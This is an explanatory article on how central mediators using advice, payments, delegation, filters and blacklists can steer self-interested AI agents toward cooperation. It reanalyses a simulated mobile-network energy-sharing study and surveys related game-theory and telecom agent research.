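# Can a central mediator steer self-interested AI agents toward cooperation?

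## What does a mediator do, and how do free, recommended and imposed rules differ?

In game theory and computer science, a mediator is a third party that may carry messages between decision-makers, advise them, pay them, act for them or punish them. Researchers study mediators because self-interested decision-makers can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached.

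The problem now arises between AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own actions. An agent may have to deal with agents that other companies built for other users. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde imagines a platform where such agents buy services from one another, share resources and negotiate. The platform's designer may have little say over the agents' goals but can still change the setting in which they meet, for example by adding a mediator.

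### The prisoner's dilemma

Two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models using payoffs where a cooperating agent gives up 1 point and the other agent gains 2.

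If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting gives A more either way, so it is A's dominant action. Formally, action $a$ strictly dominates action $a'$ for player $i$ if $u_i(a, a_{-i}) > u_i(a', a_{-i})$ for every combination $a_{-i}$ of the other players' actions, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. B faces the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1.

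Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Social welfare, the sum of the payoffs, is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so the only equilibrium has the lowest social welfare of the four outcomes. Game theorists call this kind of conflict between individual incentives and social welfare a social dilemma.

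An agent that cooperated out of decency would be playing a game with different payoffs, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything an agent cares about. A self-interested agent puts no weight on the other's points. It may still have a reason to cooperate if the same two agents expect to meet again. Each can then answer a defection today with one tomorrow, so cooperation can survive without a third party. That threat is missing in a single encounter.

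### How software agents come to defect

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation it observes. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and a training algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected. The goal is to maximize the expected return $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the other agent cooperates with probability $p$. Cooperating then earns $2p$ on average, and defecting earns $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting earns exactly 1 more whatever $p$ is, so training pushes both agents toward always defecting. According to Tewolde and colleagues, earlier work supports this, finding that agents that learn independently in one-shot dilemmas tend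 to converge on defection.

A language-model agent can play a game without practice. It reads a description of the rules, the payoffs and its goal, then writes an answer that a program turns into a move. *CoopEval* instructed each model to maximise its own points and let it answer with a probability for each action. The actions had neutral tags instead of their usual names, so that a model could not simply repeat what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma. Across four social dilemmas, the recent models almost always defected, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The models rarely mentioned trust or the common good in their written reasoning.

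A different instruction might well have produced more cooperation. Tewolde responds that the operator of an open platform cannot assume that every user will give the same moral instruction, or that the instruction will hold up when agents with higher payoffs replace the others.

### What a mediator can do about it

Mediators differ in how much they can do without an agent's consent. The weakest kind only relays messages. Agents A and B can promise to cooperate, but this doesn't change the payoffs, and each still gains a point by breaking its promise. A mediator that also recommends actions has the same problem. Recommendations help agents settle on one equilibrium in games that have several (the theory of correlated equilibrium covers this), but Tewolde and colleagues list both talk and recommendations among the devices that cannot resolve a social dilemma, because defection stays dominant.

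A mediator can use payments to make cooperation the dominant action. Suppose the mediator pays 1.5 to any agent that cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3.5 against a cooperator, where defecting earns 3, and 1.5 against a defector, where defecting earns 1. When both agents cooperate, the mediator pays 3 in total, which is more than the 2 points of welfare that the agents gain. The money can also come from the agents themselves. If a contract makes a lone defector pay 2 points to its victim, the defector ends with 1 and the victim with 2. Both agents then do best to cooperate, so neither ever has to pay, but someone must be able to collect the payment if one defects.

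A mediator can also play on an agent's behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define such a mediator as a reliable party that may ask agents for the right to play for them but cannot enforce behaviour, so any agent can still play for itself. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one alongside learning agents. In the dilemma, the mediator could announce that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. If both delegate, they get 2 each. If one then withdraws and defects, the mediator defects for the other, and the agent that withdrew gets 1. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium, but not the only one. If B plays for itself and defects, A gains nothing by delegating, so both can remain at 1 each.

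Under the rules described so far, an agent can ignore the mediator and play exactly as before. Fines and exclusion remove that option. Defecting always brings 1 extra point, so any fine above 1 makes cooperation dominant if the mediator catches every defection. If it catches only a fraction $q$ of them, the fine has to exceed $1/q$, which is 2 if half go unnoticed and 10 if nine in ten do. Exclusion cannot deter defection in a single encounter, but it can be enough in a series of them, since an agent that misses one round of mutual cooperation loses 2 points to gain 1.

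The strongest form of mediator makes defection impossible. If all moves pass through it and it blocks any defection, both agents must cooperate, and each gets 2.

### The three regimes

*Evaluating Inter-Operator Cooperation Scenarios to Save Radio Access Network Energy* (Marjou, Radier and colleagues, 2022) compared free, recommended and imposed settings for a service that carried messages between simulated mobile-phone operators. The same terms also fit other mediators. Under free rules, the mediator only passes messages on. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents may exchange promises, and then each defects. Under recommended rules, the mediator advises each agent to cooperate before it moves, but there is no penalty for ignoring the advice. Under imposed rules, the mediator either rejects a defection or penalizes the agent for it. In the operators' imposed setting, the service rejected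 offers made out of turn and suspended operators that refused their turn too often.

Payment and delegation lie between recommended and imposed rules, because they change what an agent can gain but leave it free to stay out. So if imposed rules beat recommended ones in the experiments, compulsion may still not have been necessary. A payment or an offer to act for the agents might have worked as well.

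### From social laws to electronic institutions

Researchers on multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies many programs acting in one environment, were working on rules for agents long before language models. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, started from a plan to fill a Stanford building with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. A single programmer for all the robots would have to foresee every interaction and start again whenever a robot joined. If the robots instead negotiated at each encounter or appealed to a central controller, they might have to stop at every step or swamp the controller with requests. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a middle option, a social law that every programmer accepts in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid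 head-on collisions without having to negotiate.

A law can be stricter than necessary. For robots on a grid of $n$ by $n$ points, the strictest law in the paper makes them all follow one fixed, snaking circuit. This prevents collisions, but a robot may have to tour the entire grid to reach an adjacent point, which takes on the order of $n^2$ steps. If robots can sense their immediate neighbours, a looser law with one-way lanes and priority rules also works. Within those rules, each robot can plan its own route, which is close to the shortest.

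Both laws depend on programmers who obey. They have good reason to obey the law to keep right, since driving on the left among robots that keep right only causes crashes. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent earns more by defecting than by cooperating. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, pointed out that some laws become irrational to follow once each agent has its own designer, and asked which laws would be stable. The agents in this model are cautious and judge an action by its worst possible result. Under a stable law, no forbidden action guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do while the other agent obeys. No stable law for the prisoner's dilemma secures 2 points for each agent, because the law would have to forbid both agents to defect, and an agent that defects against an obedient partner is sure of 3.

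Electronic institutions are software meeting places, such as markets, that control which messages an agent may send and when. They no longer assume that agents will obey. *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents a general program for running them, meant for self-interested agents written by different parties. Agents in AMELI never communicate directly. Each one sends its messages to a "governor", a program that forwards them to a manager, which checks them against the protocol. In one example, a buyer in an auction tried to bid 18 euros for zero units. The manager rejected the bid, and the governor notified the buyer. Governors also keep track of debts. When an agent accepts an offer, its obligation to pay stays on record until it pays.

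Rejecting the bid was regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible. A sanction leaves the action possible and punishes it afterwards. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, 2013) credits Jones and Sergot with drawing this distinction for computer systems. It also shows that a mediator often cannot choose freely between the two, because regimentation works only within the mediator's own system. A bank's software can refuse to let an account go below zero, but it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Similarly, a marketplace cannot physically make a seller ship the goods.

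Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the difference using a game tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of moves. Regimentation removes the branch that leads to a violation. A perfect sanction leaves the branch but changes the payoffs at its end so that a rational agent will not take it. They also describe a softer form of regimentation, in which the system lets an action happen, checks the result and undoes the action if the result is unacceptable, as a database cancels an update that conflicts with another.

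Regimentation makes a system predictable, but it gives agents no way around a mistaken rule. Sanctions can fail in more ways. Someone has to notice the violation, and *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which applies this older work to language-model agents, identifies monitoring as its persistent technical bottleneck. Very heavy penalties can also backfire, because an agent that has already broken one rule may have nothing left to lose by breaking more. If the enforcer is itself an agent, it has its own payoffs. Grossi and colleagues observe that it may fail to punish violations unless another rule gives it a reason to, and that rule needs enforcing too.

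### What would count as success

Marjou and colleagues score their mediator on four measures, which also serve for the prisoner's dilemma. Efficiency places the welfare reached, $W$, between the level when all defect, $W_D$, and the level when all cooperate, $W_C$:

$$E = \frac{W - W_D}{W_C - W_D}$$

Mutual defection scores 0, a lone defector and its victim score 1/2 between them, and mutual cooperation scores 1.

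Safety measures how well an agent avoids exploitation. It compares the agent's payoff among defectors with the payoff it would get there by defecting, and a score of 1 means the agent loses nothing. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 where it could have had 1. Dividing that loss by 3, the gap between the best and worst payoffs in the game, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a safety of 2/3. An agent that always defects scores 1, so high safety alone is not evidence of cooperation.

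Incentive-compatibility measures the opposite case, whether an agent among cooperators earns more by cooperating too. Without a mediator the score is (2 − 3)/3, or −1/3, and any fine above 1 makes it positive. An agent that can quit the mediator and still play against those who stayed will escape the fine and collect 3, so a mediator that cannot stop agents from leaving must also offer them at least as much as they could get outside.

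Marjou and colleagues measure fairness with Jain's index, $(\sum_i e_i)^2 / (N \sum_i e_i^2)$, where $e_i$ is what agent $i$ gained and $N$ is the number of agents. The index is 1 when all agents gain the same amount and $1/N$ when one agent takes everything. Two agents that both defect also score 1, because their shares are equal.

All four measures cover only the agents in the game. If A and B are rival sellers and cooperating means keeping prices high, a mediator could score well on all four while buyers pay more. Tewolde therefore wants evaluators to ask who benefits from cooperation and who is harmed by it.

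## Which rules made learning agents cooperate in the mobile-network experiment?

Marjou and colleagues tested free, recommended and imposed rules on a practical problem at Orange, the French telephone company. Few customers use a mobile network at night, but most of its radio access network (the base stations and antennas that phones connect to) has to stay on for them. According to Orange's *Save Even More Energy with Cooperative AI*, a short account of the research for general readers, radio access accounts for 80 to 90% of the energy a carrier's networks use. In a country with four carriers, four nearly idle networks cover the same area at night.

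The carriers could instead take turns, with one keeping its network on each night to serve everybody's customers while the others switched theirs off. Marjou and colleagues simulated this with learning agents in place of the carriers, and varied the rules of the service that relayed the agents' messages.

### What a night costs

An operator's cost for a night depends on the state of its network. A network that is off costs 0.01, one that is on for its own customers costs 0.90, and one that is on for everybody costs 1.00. If four operators take turns, each pays 1.00 once and 0.01 three times in four nights. That makes 1.03, or about 0.26 a night, against 0.90 for an operator that runs its own network every night. With $N$ operators the nightly cost of rotation is

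$$c(N) = \frac{1.00 + 0.01\,(N-1)}{N}$$

which is 0.34 for three operators, 0.13 for eight and 0.11 for ten.

On any single night, though, serving everybody is never an operator's cheapest choice. If no one else is serving everybody, doing so costs 1.00, while staying on for only its own customers costs 0.90. If another operator is serving everybody, switching off costs only 0.01. The host pays an extra 0.10 and saves each of the others 0.89, but it gets nothing back unless they host on another night.

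Marjou and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with two operators over two nights, counting costs as negative payoffs. If the operators take turns serving, each gets $R = -(1.00 + 0.01) = -1.01$. If both refuse to serve, each gets $P = -(0.90 + 0.90) = -1.80$. If one serves both nights while the other stays off, the one serving gets $S = -(1.00 + 1.00) = -2.00$ and the other gets $T = -0.02$. (The study's text swaps the values of $P$ and $S$, but its payoff table defines them correctly.) These payoffs follow the order of a prisoner's dilemma, $T > R > P > S$.

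*Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning* (Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2022), which Marjou co-wrote, requires a social dilemma to satisfy $R > \tfrac{1}{2}(S+T)$, so that mutual cooperation beats a mix of exploiting and being exploited. The payoffs here don't meet that condition, because both sides equal −1.01. The two operators together use 2.02 units of energy whether they share the work or one of them does all of it, so the total energy saved doesn't show whether they are taking turns.

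### The messages and the three modes

The agents negotiate over who will serve customers. An operator can offer to carry everyone's customers or demand that another operator take on its customers. If an offer goes through, the operator that made it stays on and the rest can switch off. If none does, each operator runs its own network. A shared ledger records how much energy each operator has used, which shows who has carried the load.

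Under free rules, the service only passes these messages along. Under recommended rules, it also announces whose turn it is to serve. Operators can ignore the announcement and are better off refusing, so theory gives little reason to expect them to follow it. Under imposed rules, the service enforces the same announcement with a filter that rejects offers made out of turn and a blacklist for operators that refuse their turn too often.

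Marjou and colleagues trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy. No agent got a bonus for the others' savings. The researchers tested groups of 3, 4, 8 and 10 operators in each mode, with five runs of 100 episodes for each combination.

### What the four measures can detect

With four operators, welfare is −3.60 if all defect and −1.03 if all cooperate, so a group whose total cost is $K$ has an efficiency of

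$$E = \frac{3.60 - K}{2.57}$$

For safety and incentive-compatibility, write $V(x \mid y)$ for the payoff of an operator that plays $x$ while all the others play $y$, with $C$ for cooperating and $D$ for defecting, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and worst payoffs, here $1.00 - 0.01 = 0.99$. Then

$$\text{Safety} = 1 - \frac{V(D \mid D) - V(C \mid D)}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{IC} = \frac{V(C \mid C) - V(D \mid C)}{\Delta}$$

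An operator that keeps serving a group of defectors pays 1.00 when it could have paid 0.90, so being exploited adds little to what it pays and its safety is still about 0.90. Operators gain more by exploiting others. In a group of four, an operator that never serves while the others are willing hosts pays 0.01 instead of 0.26, which gives an incentive-compatibility of −0.25. If the others blacklist the defector, it pays 0.90 a night and the score rises to $(0.90 - 0.26)/0.99$, or about 0.65. The same calculation gives 0.57 for three operators and 0.80 for ten.

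The fourth measure, fairness, is Jain's index applied to the operators' savings. It captures unequal savings that efficiency misses, but only partly. If one of four operators serves every night, it loses 0.10 compared with operating alone, while each of the others saves 0.89. Efficiency is then 1, and Jain's index is 0.69. With ten operators and one of them always serving, the index is 0.88, because nine of the ten savings are equal. The index can therefore be fairly high even when one operator would be better off leaving.

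### The results

The table gives the average efficiency in each mode.

| Rules | 3 operators | 4 operators | 8 operators | 10 operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Recommended | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Imposed | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Marjou and colleagues concluded that the imposed rules were the best of the three. Small groups of three or four operators saved almost nothing when left to themselves, and advice made no difference. Imposed rules brought them nearly all the possible savings.

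The results for larger groups are harder to interpret because the runs differed so much. The averages of 0.41 and 0.42 have a spread of about 0.47 either way, and the 0.78 has a spread of 0.37. Runs that each either succeeded or failed completely would produce roughly these numbers. Two successes in five runs give an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and four in five give 0.80 and 0.40. The 0.78 therefore probably reflects four groups of ten operators that learned to cooperate and one that didn't, rather than five groups that each reached a deal most of the time.

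If so, the sample size is five, however many episodes each run contains. If the rules made no difference, a split of five successes against none, as with three or four operators, would occur less than 1% of the time. But a split at least as uneven as four against two would occur about half the time, so the advantage of advice over free rules at ten operators could easily be luck. Five successes against four isn't enough evidence that imposed rules beat advice at that size either. The imposed mode clearly added reliability there, in that none of its runs seems to have failed.

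It is also odd that cooperation without enforcement became more common as groups grew, since a larger group usually makes it easier to leave the job to somebody else. One possible explanation is that only one operator has to offer. Suppose that early in training, when agents still act largely at random, each has a 5% chance of offering at a given step. The chance that at least one offers is then 14% with three operators and 40% with ten, so larger groups would reach a deal by chance more often and have more to learn from. Another possible explanation is that rotation saves each member more in a larger group, 0.79 a night with ten operators against 0.56 with three. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

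Incentive-compatibility scores stayed near zero outside the imposed mode, but a group can score near zero because its agents don't cooperate. If the other agents have learned to refuse, an operator has no willing hosts to exploit and pays about 0.90 whether or not it is willing to serve. The low scores therefore don't show that the temptation to defect had nearly vanished.

### Which of the imposed rules did the work?

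The imposed mode differs from the recommended one in two respects, the filter on offers and the blacklist, and Marjou and colleagues didn't test either alone. The gap between 0.01 and 0.99 at four operators could therefore come from either difference or from both, so it doesn't show that punishment was necessary.

The filter may well explain much of the cooperation. It looks like a fairness rule because it stops a generous operator from serving out of turn, but it also reduces the incentive to refuse. Under recommended rules, the operator whose turn it is can hold out until another offers to serve, then switch off and pay 0.01. Under imposed rules, nobody else's offer counts, so holding out no longer gets the operator a night off. The service would have removed that incentive without fining or suspending anyone.

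The blacklist is also a strong threat, even without a filter. In a four-operator rotation, an operator that refuses its turn saves at most 0.99, and only if another operator steps in. If the others then exclude it, it loses 0.90 instead of 0.01 on each night when they would have served it, so two nights of exclusion outweigh the gain from refusing.

Exclusion may produce cooperation without a mediator. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) tested selfish agents that learned to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents matched at random learned always to defect, but when they could choose their partners, they learned to cooperate with good ones and punish bad ones. This is much like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Choosing partners in effect lets each agent keep its own blacklist. The operators'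 problem is different because one host serves the whole group, and the whole group has to keep a refuser out. Still, the result makes exclusion a good candidate for the rule that made the operators cooperate.

Testing the announcement with only the filter, and then with only the blacklist, would have settled much of this. The answer matters to a designer because a filter requires control over the messages, while a blacklist requires a way to turn away an operator's customers and someone to decide how many refusals are too many.

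### Does a favour tonight count tomorrow?

Rotation is worthwhile because each host is a guest on the other nights. But each episode in the experiment is a single negotiation, and a reinforcement-learning agent learns only from rewards that arrive before its episode ends. If the return covers only that negotiation, an agent that hosts loses 1.00, and the benefit of its later nights as a guest isn't counted. The ledger lets a rule use information about earlier nights, but it doesn't add rewards from later nights to the return.

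On this reading, the agents were playing a waiting game. Without discounting, an operator loses about 0.99 by refusing for ten steps and 1.00 by serving at once. Refusing to the end is only 0.01 better, but an operator avoids most of the loss if another gives in first. Discounting favors refusal further, because later losses count for less. So it isn't surprising that small groups got stuck, or that runs with the same settings ended in opposite ways when serving and refusing differed so little.

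Real operators would meet again the next night. Take the four-operator rotation, and suppose the others stop serving any operator that refuses its turn. Let $\delta$ be the weight that an operator puts on tomorrow's costs relative to today's. In the most tempting case, where someone else steps in tonight, keeping one's turn is worthwhile if

$$0.99 \le 0.89(\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3) - 0.10\,\delta^4 + 0.89(\delta^5 + \delta^6 + \delta^7) - \dots$$

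The left side is what the operator saves tonight by refusing. On the right, 0.89 is what it loses each night the others would have served it, and 0.10 is what it saves each time its own turn returns. The condition holds when $\delta$ is above roughly 0.55, which is easily true of companies that care about tomorrow's electricity bill almost as much as tonight's. Patient operators could therefore keep up a rotation under free rules, provided they can see who refused, which the ledger allows, and can agree to exclude that operator.

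They might still not find the arrangement by trial and error. *A Multi-agent OpenAI Gym Environment for Telecom Providers Cooperation*, which describes an earlier simulator from the same group, models the sharing of radio resources as a repeated social dilemma. Le Gléau and colleagues thought that learned policies alone would settle on a poor equilibrium, so they added reciprocity by hand.

The agents first practise against copies of themselves and learn a set of policies, each of which helps a different selection of the other players. During the game, an agent estimates from the others' moves how much each one is cooperating, and picks the policy that reciprocates. The test was a game in which four players collect coloured coins. A player gains 2 points whenever anyone picks up a coin of its colour, and loses 1 point for picking up another player's coin. In some versions, A can help only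 B, B can help only C, and so on in a circle, so no player can repay the one who helped it. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails in these versions, but the new method traces the whole circle of favours. It did better than selfish play, although the agents had trouble working out who was cooperating with whom.

Le Gléau and colleagues ruled out a central third party that changes the payoffs because it didn't fit their aim. Two months later, Marjou and some of the same co-authors built the operator study around one. The imposed rules beat agents without any built-in reciprocity, but those agents are a weak baseline, so a direct comparison between the two approaches would have been valuable.

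### Identical operators with identical algorithms

All the agents in the experiment learned with PPO, which may not represent learning agents well. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares many algorithms on games that mix cooperation with competition. In one group of games, PPO agents that each learned independently averaged 13,489 points, compared with 17,595 for random play, 33,066 for tit-for-tat, and close to 70,000 for the best learning methods. These games differ from the operators' negotiation, so the ranking may not carry over. But since PPO can do worse than random play in such games, relying on it may make free rules look less effective than they are.

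Agents with different learning algorithms would be another test of the rules, since an operator can't choose its competitors' software. In *Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing*, Elliott, Metcalf and Habibi (2026) had radars with different algorithms, including PPO, share a 100 MHz band with no mediator and no way to communicate. Each radar sent a short pulse, listened for nineteen times as long and then chose its next frequency and bandwidth. A method that adjusts its own learning settings during training earned the best average reward in the five multi-radar scenarios and kept collisions low.

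Under free rules, each agent seeks only its own reward, but Elliott and colleagues built a penalty for intruding into that reward. A band stays reserved for a radar between its pulses, and a second radar that transmits there takes a heavy penalty while the first takes none. Listening in a band that others occupy carries a penalty one-thirtieth as large. The simulation applies these penalties automatically. Between real companies, somebody would have to detect the intruder and enforce the penalty, which is the service's job under imposed rules.

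The operators in the experiment also have the same size and costs, so taking equal turns is an obvious arrangement. *Resource and location sharing in wireless networks* (2023) studied sharing between operators using the positions of all base stations in the Netherlands, and found that running every network as one was beneficial overall. But in a model where operators have different numbers of stations, who gains depends on how often their stations are in the same places. Everyone gains when there is little overlap, but with enough overlap the larger operator no longer benefits, because the smaller one adds hardly any new coverage. A blacklist would not deter an operator that prefers not to share, so the imposed rules would need to offer it something, perhaps fewer turns or a payment.

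The simulation also ignores quality of service. Carrying ten operators' customers on one network costs the same 1.00 as carrying three operators' customers. Rotation would still save energy under a more realistic price. If each guest operator added 0.10 to the host's costs, serving ten operators' customers for a night would cost 1.90, and rotation would average only 0.19 a night for each operator. But if customers notice that their phones work worse on some nights, an operator has a reason to refuse to be a guest, and the four measures would not capture that.

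Orange reports in its article that some rules led the carriers to cooperate and alternate shifts well, while others let one carrier exploit a loophole at the expense of the rest. In the article, Marjou says the purpose is to test different sets of rules to make sure that a system is reliable and fair before anyone adopts it.

### Network agents since 2022

No one seems to have published a replication of the experiment. Researchers have since used language-model agents to compare three similar regimes, though not for mobile networks. Most newer telecommunications work also uses language models, and it more often studies how agents can divide capacity than how to stop them from free-riding.

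*Agoran* comes closest to the operators' service. In it, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) built a marketplace for "slices", shares of one physical network that different customers use for different purposes. An optimizer first computes three possible divisions, none of which can be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. Each customer's agent picks its favourite and gives reasons. A mediator then recommends one, and the talks continue until everybody accepts the same division. The mediator only makes recommendations, but a separate language model reads the messages and can warn agents for manipulation or abuse, or fine them, which reduces their influence. It can also reward constructive behaviour with credits.

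On a working 5G test network, the system raised the throughput of high-speed slices by 37% and cut delays on time-critical ones by 73% compared with a fixed allocation. These gains could come from the optimizer, so they provide little evidence about the mediator's effect. In a more informative test of enforcement, Chatzistefanidis and colleagues gave agents different personalities, including a "toxic" one, and measured how far each agent's proposals were from the emerging consensus. Warnings reduced this distance by about 20% for toxic agents.

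That is a much smaller effect than the jump from 0.01 to 0.99, but the two numbers measure different things. The toxic agents were difficult because their instructions gave them that personality, while Orange's agents refused because it was in their interest. Moving closer to a consensus is also not the same as raising welfare. When the enforcer had to tell toxic agents from merely disagreeable ones, it missed 40 of 270 toxic messages and flagged 12 of 180 harmless ones. A mistaken warning does little damage, but a blacklist based on the same judgement would shut out some agents for bargaining hard.

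*BLAST* (Abognah and Basir, 2026) compares three sets of binding rules for language-model agents that trade the right to use radio frequencies. A program on a shared ledger runs the sale, so no agent can change the outcome afterwards. One seller and three buyers traded 25 blocks of spectrum under a posted price, an auction where the winner pays its own bid, and an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. In theory, the second-highest-bid auction is best for welfare, because a buyer can do no better than bid what the spectrum is worth to it.

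When the buyers valued the spectrum differently, the second-price auction produced the largest total gain, 3,050 dollars against 2,775 for the posted price and 2,600 for the first-price auction. When all three buyers valued it equally, the second-price auction and the posted price tied at 4,050 dollars. In that case, buyers in the auction paid an average of 20 dollars per megahertz, exactly what the spectrum was worth to them, so the whole gain went to the seller. At the posted price they paid 7.50. Abognah and Basir call the second-price auction the optimal choice for welfare, but that is too strong when valuations are equal, because the posted price did just as well. Enforcement was equally strict throughout, so the differences in who gained came from the content of the rules.

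Other designs use a mediator to bring the parties' positions closer together. In *Policy-Driven Orchestration Framework for Multi-Operator Non-Terrestrial Networks* (2026), two satellite operators start with restrictions that leave no acceptable route for a user's data. A central coordinator and the operators then relax their restrictions step by step. In one sequence, a route opens once the first operator drops its requirement to avoid certain satellites. The negotiation takes a different path depending on who concedes first.

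Several recent systems have the agents bargain directly. In *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (2025), two agents divide bandwidth and computing power over several rounds, because a single take-it-or-leave-it offer would favour the agent that moves first. In *AI-Native Orchestration in the 6G Continuum* (2026), one agent represents road-safety traffic and the other represents high-speed data, and they compete for 550 megabits per second and one pool of processing power. Saving energy is again the aim in an example from *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025), where a radio agent and a computing agent reached a deal that saved 25%. But both had been told to save energy, so neither had much to gain by leaving that to the other. Orange's operators did have that temptation, so success among agents with a common goal doesn't show that the operators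 could have cooperated without enforcement.

A threat of exclusion also appears in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (2026), where language-model agents bargain through a mediator over the output of solar panels, diesel generators and batteries on a power grid. The mediator proposes a weighted average of their positions and gives more weight to more flexible agents. Each agent is warned in its instructions that it will not be considered in future if there is no agreement within ten rounds. This threat applies to every agent, whereas Orange's blacklist applied only to the operator that refused its turn. An agent that has already made large concessions therefore has the same reason to fear a breakdown as the one that caused it.

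## When do advice and payments change what a self-interested agent does?

Advice failed in Orange's small groups because the operator whose turn it was to serve paid less by refusing. Advice is more likely to work when agents want to act together and only need to agree on how. Payments can work in both situations, but the amount needed depends on whether an agent would be tempted to break the arrangement while everyone else keeps to it.

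### Agreeing on a message format

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz describe two companies whose agents will negotiate with each other. Each company chooses whether its agent writes free-form language or structured messages. Company 1 has a powerful language model and prefers free-form language. Company 2 has a weaker model and pays more to process language, so it prefers structured messages. If the formats differ, the agents misunderstand each other and each company loses 2 points.

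| | Company 2: language | Company 2: structured |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1: language** | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| **Company 1: structured** | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Neither company has a dominant action, since each does best to match the other. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria with a social welfare of 8. Coordinating is difficult because the companies choose at the same time and prefer different matches.

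The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each company chooses at random. Company 1 picks language with probability 7/12. Company 2 then expects $3\cdot\frac{7}{12}-2\cdot\frac{5}{12}=\frac{11}{12}$ from language and $5\cdot\frac{5}{12}-2\cdot\frac{7}{12}=\frac{11}{12}$ from structured messages, so it is indifferent. Company 2 picks language with probability 5/12, which makes company 1 indifferent too. The companies choose different formats slightly more than half the time, and their expected payoffs total only 11/6.

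A mediator can solve this by flipping a coin and recommending language to both companies on heads and structured messages to both on tails. If company 1 hears "language", it knows that company 2 heard the same, so obeying earns 5 and switching loses 2. If it hears "structured", obeying earns 3 and switching again loses 2. Company 2 faces the same comparison with the 5 and the 3 swapped. Both companies therefore obey without the mediator paying or threatening either of them. Each earns 4 on average, and their total is always 8.

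### When an agent obeys a recommendation

The coin flip is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a combination of actions from a probability distribution $\xi$ that every agent knows, then privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every agent $i$, every action $a_i$ that the mediator might recommend to it and every alternative $a_i'$,

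$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \xi(a_i, a_{-i})\,\big[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\big] \ge 0.$$

The bracket is what agent $i$ gains by obeying when the others play $a_{-i}$. The sum weights each case by how often the mediator recommends it, so the condition requires that, if the others obey, obeying is on average at least as good as switching. Every Nash equilibrium, including mixed ones, satisfies this condition. Because the conditions are linear in $\xi$, a mediator that knows the payoffs can find the best correlated equilibrium with linear programming, a fast standard method.

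In the format game, the mediator could flip its coin in public, but in the game of Chicken, privacy matters. Suppose two agents want the same server at the same time. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one goes ahead, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go ahead, the server crashes and each gets 0. The mediator picks one of three plans with equal probability: both wait, only the first goes ahead, or only the second does.

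An agent that the mediator tells to go ahead knows the other will wait, so it obeys and gets 7 instead of the 6 it would get by waiting. An agent told to wait can't tell whether the other is waiting too. Waiting earns it $(6+2)/2 = 4$ on average, and going ahead earns $(7+0)/2 = 3.5$, so it also obeys. Each agent averages 5, against 4.5 if they simply took turns going ahead. But if an agent learned that both had been told to wait, it would go ahead, and the scheme would fail.

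### Why advice fails in the prisoner's dilemma

No such scheme can produce cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the mediator sometimes tells agent A to cooperate. Obeying costs A exactly 1 point whatever B does, so the bracket in the obedience condition is always −1, and the condition becomes

$$-\xi(C,C) - \xi(C,D) \ge 0.$$

Probabilities can't be negative, so both must be zero, and the mediator never tells A to cooperate. The same holds for B, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. Keeping the recommendations private doesn't help, because A prefers to defect whatever it expects B to do. The same argument applies to any strictly dominated action in any game.

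The proof covers a single encounter between agents that know the payoffs. If they expect to meet again, a mediator can recommend a whole strategy, such as cooperating until the other defects, and each agent may have good reason to follow it. Advice can also have more effect when agents hold private information, which the next section covers.

Even where advice can work, whether it does depends on what agents expect of each other. If company 1 expects company 2 to ignore the coin and always choose structured messages, company 1 should ignore the coin too. The coin adds a good equilibrium to the game without removing the old ones.

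### Promises that the mediator never has to keep

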